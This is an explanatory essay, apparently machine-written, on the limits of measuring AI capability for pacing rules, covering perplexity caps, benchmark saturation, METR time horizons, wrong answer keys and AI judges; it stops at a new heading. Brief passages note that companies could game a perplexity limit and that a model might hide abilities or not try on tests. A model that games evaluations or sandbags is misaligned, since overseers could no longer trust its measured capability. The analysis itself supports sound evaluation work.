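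A rule that sets a capability level, unlike one that sets a speed, doesn't require equal steps on the scale to mean equal gains. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. We need only an order to tell whether a model is above that level, provided everyone uses the same order.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recommends comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means a typical probability of about one half. Pachocki proposes that companies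 agree not to go below a certain value until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Log-perplexity looks like a physical measurement, but it has scale problems of its own:

- The unit differs between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. If two models find a passage equally predictable overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they could score 0.78 and 0.60. Counting per character on a shared text would fix this.
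- Nobody knows the lowest possible value, since some text is impossible to predict. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4.
- It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers.

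The last problem seems the most serious because it affects the order of the models, not just the spacing between them. Two models can score the same on the regulated measure while one is far more capable. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures alongside it.

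Different measures show progress speeding up at different times. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A rescaling would have to stretch the earlier part of the scale sevenfold to remove this change, so the choice of curve is unlikely to explain it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Their ECI scores differ by 26 points. A limit on the speed of pretraining would have registered almost no progress in those years.

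Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favor such a limit as one part of a larger set of rules, but they warn that companies could game it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

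A regulator could also avoid capability scales by limiting the inputs to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing power away from work on improving capabilities and disclose how they use it, with independent auditors checking. A share of computing power is on a ratio scale, so 15% is half of 30% at every company. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That estimate is much less certain than the percentage, because it depends on how much progress a company can make with less computing power.

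## What does a test miss once its subjects outgrow it?

A rule that keeps AI models below some level of capability needs tests that can distinguish between models at that level. An agent outgrows a test when it can answer nearly all the questions, or when it has abilities that the test leaves out. Either way, the results can make two agents look easier to rank than they are.

### Ceilings

Suppose questions come in five levels of difficulty, and an agent's true result on a task is the highest level it can pass. Two new agents, A and B, attempt two tasks, but the examiner has no questions above level 3 for the first task. Level 3 is therefore that task's ceiling, the level above which agents with different true results get the same measured result.

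| Agent | True results | True total | Recorded results | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2 | 7 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| B | 3, 3 | 6 | 3, 3 | 6 |

The agents are incomparable, but their test scores make B appear to dominate A. A's total falls from 7 to 5 while B's stays at 6, so the order of the totals reverses. A buyer who relied on these scores and needed level 5 work on the first task would choose B, which can't do it.

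A ceiling can make two agents' scores on a task equal, but it can't reverse their order. So if one agent dominates another, the recorded results show either the same dominance or a tie. If two agents look incomparable in the recorded results, they really are, because each has a real lead on some task.

Most tests become uninformative well before anyone gets full marks, and item response theory gives the rate at which this happens. If an agent answers a question (an "item") correctly with probability P, and the item's slope is a, the item's information about the agent's ability is a²P(1−P). This is largest when P is one half and close to zero when the agent is almost certain to be right. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error (the typical error in the estimated ability) is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

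Suppose a test has 100 items of equal difficulty, each with a slope of 1. For an agent whose ability matches that difficulty, each item contributes 0.25 units of information. The total is 25, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2.

| Agent's ability above the items' level | Expected right answers | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50 | 0.2 | almost none |
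| 2 units | 88 | 0.31 | almost none |
| 4 units | 98.2 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 6 units | 99.8 | 2.0 | 78% |

The last two agents differ by two units, but the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.1, so the test doesn't reliably show which is better. With 100 items halfway between their levels, that error would be about 0.3, and the stronger agent would be obvious. More of the old items would hardly help, because it would take about 10,000 of them to measure the strongest agent as precisely as 100 items at its own level would.

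A perfect score puts a lower limit on an agent's ability but no upper limit. An agent less than about 3.5 units above the items' level has under a 5% chance of getting all 100 items right.

### Tasks that nobody thought of

Adding a task can end one agent's dominance over another, but no number of added tasks can reverse it, because the first agent is still ahead on at least one of the original tasks.

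A real test contains only some of the tasks that matter. Leaving tasks out can make two incomparable agents look ranked, but it can't make two ranked agents look incomparable. Examiners who can't conceive of some abilities will therefore judge too many pairs comparable. A ranking by weighted total is less robust, because one extra task can reverse it.

For example, an examiner who tests animals' hearing only with sounds that people can hear might find that dogs do at least as well as bats at every pitch tested. Bats hear pitches far above a dog's range, but the examiner would have to know that such sounds exist to test with them.

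An AI model's measured ability already depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time) come mostly from software work. METR (2026) notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models see poorly. A model with a four-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on these visual tasks. Examiners could easily think of testing computer use because people use screens every day, but they are less likely to think of testing an ability that people lack.

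### How many benchmarks have models outgrown?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models score near the benchmark's apparent maximum. Models can reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it, since it may still separate models that are better than people.

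For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's standard error. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is large. They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

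The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives an index of 0.95, but using all 400 gives 0.38. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models tied at 20% would get an index of 1, even though much higher scores are possible.

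They also looked for features that go with lower saturation:

- Size: larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this. With the same scores, quadrupling the number of questions squares the index, so 0.8 becomes 0.64.
- Age: 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those up to two years old. The trend wasn't statistically significant.
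- Secrecy: keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so.
- Format: open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice. This is stronger evidence, since there were about 30 benchmarks of each kind.
- Expert curation: benchmarks whose questions experts had selected were less saturated than others of similar age, though differences in age still make the comparison uncertain. ARC-AGI was one of these, but GPT-6 Astra's score on the third test in that series was almost perfect.

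Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark covers a task properly, saturation may mean that the best models have mastered the task, and someone who needs only that task can choose the cheapest of them.

### METR at the top of its range

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, there were soon too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the interval's width to the model nearly saturating the tasks, and adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest ones would take people.

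METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and called this "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks," according to the news site The Decoder. In May, METR added the model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

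The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every three and a half months, that range spans more than nine months of progress. The bottom of the interval is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6. Mythos may still be clearly ahead, because comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate estimates. METR explains that models' results are correlated, so some of the error affects both alike.

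Near the ceiling, the estimates also depend more on the statistical method. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The usual method assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If there is another range above 16 hours where difficulty hardly rises, a small improvement could greatly lengthen a model's horizon, and nobody could tell without longer tasks.

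METR has since added new tasks to its test, in an update published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some should take people far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months. METR extended the test's range partly by accepting weaker evidence of difficulty, since most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

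Making a test's tasks longer also doesn't make up for the kinds of work it leaves out. Faisal cites calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used Google DeepMind and OpenAI data on real work to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 from OpenAI's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are uncertain because the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment, but gaps this large suggest that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

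Another group had the same trouble with tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. It had predicted that time horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra came so close to the ceiling that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a range, from 8 minutes to an hour.

### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in the answer key limit how high an agent can score by answering correctly. If 10 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, an agent that gets everything right scores 90. In the earlier 100-item test, even two wrong answers in the key would make a perfect agent look only about 3.9 units above the items' level.

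Unlike a low ceiling or a missing task, a faulty answer key can make an agent score lower than one it dominates. Suppose the key is wrong on ten of 100 questions. X answers all 100 correctly and scores 90. Y answers only 87 correctly, all on questions where the key is right, but gives the key's wrong answer on five others and scores 92. This could happen if Y shares the key writers' misconceptions or has seen the key.

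Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on dozens of subjects, has many such mistakes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. The exam's developers did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. At that rate, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

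The selection process probably made this worse. Epoch AI explains that the developers sent questions to human reviewers only if leading AI models had answered them incorrectly. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain after this filter. All 50 faulty questions also remain unless a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers could have caught the errors, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

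Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the exam using experts and AI models in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions, then revised flawed ones. They report that seven leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Some of the gain could come from using models as checkers, if those models favored answers that other models tend to give. The models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions or answers, which could help examiners decide what to recheck.

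Automatic checks of code can have the same fault. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that checks in SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

### Harder tests keep arriving

People have so far kept writing harder tests, so someone could argue that these problems are temporary. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and by November METR had longer tasks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes developers creating and solving new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity." Harder tests are also easy to write in some fields. In multiplication, for example, an examiner can use longer numbers and check the answers with a computer.

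In most fields it takes much more work. Test writers need many questions near the level of the agents they want to separate, with reference answers they can trust, and they have to finish before the agents improve too much. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach tasks eight times as long as today's horizon in less than 11 months, so a team that needs a year to prepare those tasks will finish too late.

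Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 160 hours would require 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that even the incomplete timings for two of METR's existing task sets took several researcher-years. The commenter expects the difficulty of making such tasks to grow exponentially while their validity falls, partly because most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't self-contained.

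Examiners can avoid some of this work by using tasks with no fixed top mark. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Examiners can compare solutions by the program's running time, without knowing the best solution in advance. But the pilot covered only one task, and a few researchers can't build such a measure for every ability.

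AI models might be able to write the harder tests themselves. For its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and according to Faisal its staff judged none of them good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest and was rated "borderline above the bar," while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. If models keep improving at this, they could relieve the shortage of test authors, but METR's staff would still have to judge which tests are good.

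## What can an examiner certify about a more capable agent?

METR's staff could still tell that most of the evaluations the models proposed weren't good enough. Models may eventually design better tests than the people judging them, or give answers that no grader can check. Several theorems limit what an examiner could then establish, but each depends on assumptions, some of which are easy to avoid in practice.

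### Inputs that look the same to the examiner

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes agents by which inputs they can tell apart. Suppose there are only four inputs, each a worked solution to a mathematics problem:

1. Sound reasoning, final answer 50
2. Flawed reasoning, final answer 50
3. Sound reasoning, final answer 80
4. Flawed reasoning, final answer 80

| Agent | Groups of solutions that look the same to it |
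|---|---|
| Full reader, which reads everything | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| Answer reader, which reads only the final answer | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| Logic reader, which checks only the reasoning | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| Non-reader | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

Each row is a partition, which divides the inputs into groups that don't overlap. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Its partition is then said to refine the other's. Refinement is a partial order, and its Hasse diagram here is a diamond, with the full reader at the top and the non-reader at the bottom. The answer reader and the logic reader are incomparable, because each separates pairs that the other can't.

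Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives and that it has no memory of earlier questions. The agent therefore gives the same reply to any two inputs that look the same to it.

Suppose the answer reader is the examiner. It can't reliably grade the question "Is the reasoning sound?", because solutions 1 and 2 look the same to it but need different replies. It can grade what Mahran calls an echo test, in which the examiner sends a solution and the examinee has to send back one that looks the same to the examiner. Here, that means a solution with the same final answer.

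The non-reader must fail this test because it gives the same reply to solutions 1 and 3, and no reply has a final answer of both 50 and 80. If it instead replies at random, answering 50 with probability p, it passes on both solutions with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the examiner sends each solution five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

An examinee that passes on all four solutions must separate everything the examiner separates. Of the 15 ways to partition four inputs, a pass leaves only four possible. The examinee may separate only what the examiner does, or it may also separate 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or both. The pass therefore puts a lower bound on what the examinee can separate, but no upper bound. A full reader might copy each solution exactly, including its flaws, but the examiner would see only the right final answers. Asking more questions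 wouldn't help, because the examiner can't make the missing distinction itself.

Mahran proves that no other test this examiner can grade would show more about which inputs the examinee separates. Failing shows less than passing, because an agent that checks the reasoning but misreads 80 as 50 fails the test even though it notices something the examiner can't. Concluding that an agent lacks an ability also requires assuming that it was trying.

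### Seeing a difference and knowing what to do about it

An agent must be able to tell solutions 1 and 2 apart to judge their reasoning correctly, but this ability isn't enough for competence. A photocopier can't do arithmetic, but it passes the echo test because it reproduces every difference between the solutions.

This limits what the theory can tell us about language models. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word separates nearly every input it receives, so its mistakes come from lacking the knowledge to use the differences. Likewise, a language model acting as examiner may copy out a flawed proof perfectly and still miss the flaw. The important limit for such examiners is probably their knowledge, which the partitions don't represent.

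The theory is more useful for choosing a panel of examiners. Together, the answer reader and the logic reader separate all four solutions. An examinee that passes both echo tests must be a full reader, which neither examiner could establish alone. Adding an examiner helps only if it separates a pair of inputs that no other examiner on the panel separates. Asking the same examiner five times can average out random errors, but it doesn't separate any more inputs.

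Mahran expects incomparable partitions to be typical of agents built in different ways. If so, a varied panel could be sharper than any single examiner available. But it is hard to check that a panel is sharp enough. An examiner doesn't notice its own blind spots when it sees inputs one at a time, and only a sharper examiner could confirm that it has none. The sharper examiner's blind spots would be equally hard to rule out.

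The partitions also treat discrimination as all or nothing, and a guaranteed pass requires testing every input. This is easy with four solutions, but nobody can test every possible prompt.

### Sources of information that make random errors

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell studied a similar order for sources of information that are sometimes wrong. One source ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful for every decision. Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when we can imitate the lower source by adding random errors to the higher one. Suppose two inspectors check parts for faults. One is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, whether or not the part is faulty. If we reverse the first inspector's verdict at random one time in four, it is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, the same as the second inspector's. The first inspector is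 therefore at least as useful as the second for every decision.

Two sources can be equally accurate yet incomparable. Suppose 50 of 100 parts are faulty. A cautious inspector flags 25 of the faulty parts and no sound ones, making 25 mistakes. A suspicious inspector also makes 25 mistakes, by flagging all 50 faulty parts and 25 sound ones.

If selling a faulty part costs $10 and scrapping a sound one costs $1, the suspicious inspector is more useful. Following its verdicts costs $25. With the cautious inspector, the best option is to scrap everything, which costs $50. If the two costs are swapped, the cautious inspector is more useful by the same amount.

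When sources make no random errors, Blackwell's order is the same as Mahran's order of sharpness. Both compare what someone could do with the information if they made the best use of it, so an examiner's accuracy alone doesn't show how useful its verdicts are.

### Judges no more accurate than the model they grade

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so companies often use one AI model to judge another's answers. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much expert labor this can save when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

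Using the judge's verdicts without correction can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Two newer models answer those 80 questions correctly, along with some that the judge gets wrong:

| Model | Correct answers | Marks from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85 | 95 |
| Second | 95 | 85 |

When a model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, it disagrees with the judge and loses a mark. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always reverses the ranking when the questions have two possible answers and every model gets right everything the judge does. If there are more possible answers, or if models miss some questions the judge gets right, the order is usually scrambled instead. They used Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the multiple-choice exam MMLU correctly, to grade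 the ten models with the highest MMLU scores. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can also rank models in the wrong order. Even if it labels 99% of each model's answers correctly, its errors can raise one model's score by a percentage point and lower another's by a point. That could reverse a true gap of less than two points, and leading models are often that close.

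Experts can correct for a judge's errors by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then check 200 other answers from the same model and accept 74% of them, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts'.

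If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, then even an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts makes each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. The main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time but no more often than the graded model is right. Each expert label is then worth at most two, so the judge can at best halve the number needed.

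For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge makes at least ten mistakes in grading them. The most useful such judge would reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. An examiner who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs about 560. If the model were right 99% of the time, and the judge still made at least as many mistakes as the model, each label would be worth at most 1.98.

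The savings were usually smaller on real benchmarks. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by less than half in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when the judge graded a stronger model.

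The limit holds only if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. If the judge makes half as many, one label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. An examiner can therefore save many more labels when checking an answer is easier than producing one. The theorem also assumes that the examiner chooses which answers to check at random. Choosing them by category can in principle do better, but it rarely helped much in the experiments.

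Dorner and colleagues point out that this also applies when the judges are crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model. The larger difficulty for an examiner facing a much more capable agent is that someone has to supply the correct labels. Halving the number of labels helps a company that can obtain some of them, but it doesn't help if nobody knows the right answers.

### Grading questions the judge can't answer

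A judge's average accuracy can hide how badly it grades the hardest questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions with definite answers. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, and business experts wrote the other 160, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts marked each response and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict.

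Five of the models also acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct response and an incorrect one and had to choose the better. Krumdick and colleagues compared its choices with the analysts' marks, separating the questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

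| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge couldn't | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

For a choice between two responses, a kappa of 0.78 means choosing correctly about 89% of the time, and 0.30 means about 65%. So GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer correctly, but not much better than chance on the others. When marking single responses right or wrong, all five judges also agreed less with the analysts on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly.

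Giving the judge a reference answer written by an expert restored most of its agreement with the analysts, so the main problem seems to have been that the judge lacked the answer, rather than that the questions it couldn't answer were harder to grade. The analysts used the same references, which may explain part of the improvement, because the judge would then tend to agree with them even where a reference was wrong.

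Writing out their own answers first didn't help any of the five judges on the questions they got wrong, and GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A subtly wrong reference could be worse than none, because it led judges to reject correct responses. Flawed references do occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent.

Reference answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as those written by people, once people had confirmed that they were correct. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen, a small model, judged better with good references than GPT-4o did with references written by models. These judges are far weaker than today's best models, which could probably answer many of the questions. But a stronger judge would face the same problem with questions that are too hard for it.

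### Can a forecaster bluff?

An examiner who is not an expert can still compare forecasts with what happens, but passing a calibration test does not show that a forecaster knows the subject. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by suitably randomizing their forecasts.

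Alvaro Sandroni generalized this in 2003 and later proved further results with Wojciech Olszewski. If a test ends after a fixed time and passes a true expert at least 95% of the time, whatever the true chances are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with a probability of about 95%, whatever the weather.

We can see why by treating the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. If the forecaster knew the weather's strategy, he could announce the true chances and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test passes true experts. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a finite game of this kind, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance gives no advantage over the best random strategy. So some random way of choosing forecasts passes about as often against any weather.

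Suppose a coin toss each night decides whether the next day has a 90% or a 10% chance of rain. A forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% every day. He is calibrated, because it rains on about half the days, and 50% is the correct probability given what he knows. The examiner can't fail him without also failing an expert in a place where the chance of rain really is 50% every day.

A second forecaster can see the coin and says 90% or 10% accordingly. The examiner starts with even odds on which forecaster is the expert. After each day, the examiner multiplies the odds in the second forecaster's favor by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the first forecaster gave it. When her more likely outcome occurs, as it does nine times in ten, the examiner multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When it doesn't, the examiner multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If her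 more likely outcome occurs on 18 of the first 20 days, the odds reach about 1,600 to 1 in her favor.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple reputation test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The examiner needs no prior knowledge of the true chances. An uninformed expert can't pass as informed by averaging over the possible chances, because the informed expert knows which chance applies each day.

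The examiner can learn from the comparison which forecaster is better informed, but not whether either is good. If it rains on half of all days at random, someone who always says 60% will beat someone who always says 10%, though both are wrong. The theorem also assumes that one of the two is informed. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of the others' forecasts. A true expert always passes this test, while false experts nearly always fail if a true one is present. When no true expert is present, a similar test can still prevent several false experts from all passing, but some true experts also fail it.

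An examiner with only one forecaster can relax other assumptions instead:

- Some true experts may fail. Stewart shows that testing generally works if the examiner has beliefs about how the world might behave, and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert.
- Not every theory is allowed. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert's theory to be one that data could teach. The expert has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed expert can pass and an uninformed one can't bluff.
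- The forecaster has limited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a quick test that, for some patterns of weather, an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving computationally hard problems.

The limit on computing power is probably the least reassuring of these when the agent is more capable than the examiner, because the agent may be much better at hard computations. Comparing two agents avoids that problem but requires a second agent whose forecasts are worth comparing.

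### Why nobody can prove that a predictor is very powerful

Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that an examiner cannot prove that a very powerful predictor is capable, although engineers can sometimes prove that a program sorts every list correctly.

A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong, which we can generate by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, this sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

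The program for the opposite sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Such predictors exist, and Legg shows that some are only slightly longer than n bits. But this minimum length also makes it impossible to prove how powerful they are once n is large enough.

We can't prove from a list of true axioms that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits, unless the axioms themselves take nearly a million bits to write. If there were such a proof, a program could check all possible proofs one by one until it found one, and then run the predictor it describes. The program would need to contain only the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which takes just 20 bits to write. But since this program would learn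 all those sequences, it would have to be about a million bits long, and the axioms would have to make up nearly all of that length.

The result concerns a claim about every sequence up to some complexity, regardless of how long learning takes. An examiner usually needs a much weaker claim. The result doesn't rule out proving that a program solves a narrower problem, or testing a predictor on the sequences that matter to the examiner. A more capable examiner using the same axioms couldn't prove the stronger claim either, so this limit doesn't come from the gap between examiner and agent.

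### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An examiner without a proof can still have good reasons to expect an agent to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superhuman AI, uses the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. A spectator who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play them herself, so she would be as good at chess as he is. An ordinary spectator can't predict his moves, but she can be almost certain that he will beat an amateur.

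Elo ratings make the same kind of prediction without any information about how either player will play. Calculating them requires only a record of past results and a rule for deciding who won. The spectator can apply that rule because recognizing checkmate is much easier than achieving it.

Grading individual moves would be much less reliable. In 2016, professional commentators at first suspected that one of AlphaGo's moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. An examiner who graded each move by whether she would have played it might mark down the most skillful ones.

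A prediction about who will win is still only as reliable as the record it is based on. Kasparov's chess results don't show how well he would play a different game. Predictions based on ratings can also be wrong about the favorite when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The record also has to come from games the player was trying to win.

### What an examiner can still establish

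An examiner can still learn quite a lot within these limits. Suppose a hospital has two AI systems that predict strokes better than its doctors do. The doctors pick 200 patients they consider equally at risk, and one system divides them into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of 100 each. A year later, 30 people in the high-risk group have had a stroke, compared with five in the low-risk group. The system can evidently separate patients who look the same to the doctors. In Mahran's terms, the strokes acted as an extra examiner and supplied a distinction that the doctors couldn't draw.

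The hospital can also compare the probabilities the two systems gave and find out which is better informed. It can estimate how accurate each one is on patients like these, although using a weaker model's predictions of the outcomes won't greatly reduce the number of patients the hospital has to follow. It can't conclude that the better system uses all the relevant information in the patients' records, since a third system might distinguish between patients whom the first two treat as the same.

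The doctors can learn all of this without understanding how the systems work, but they need to recognize a stroke when it happens. If the hospital asked the systems to design a treatment policy instead, the results might take decades to appear, and the doctors might disagree about which results were good. The hospital would then need a way to check the policies before it could compare the systems.

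## How can a less capable examiner still measure?

For some kinds of work, an examiner can check an answer that she could never have found herself. Finding two smaller numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes only seconds. An examiner can use tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find to test agents far more capable than she is. This doesn't work for every task, since a treatment policy, for example, may be as hard to check as it is to design.

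### Proofs that a computer can check

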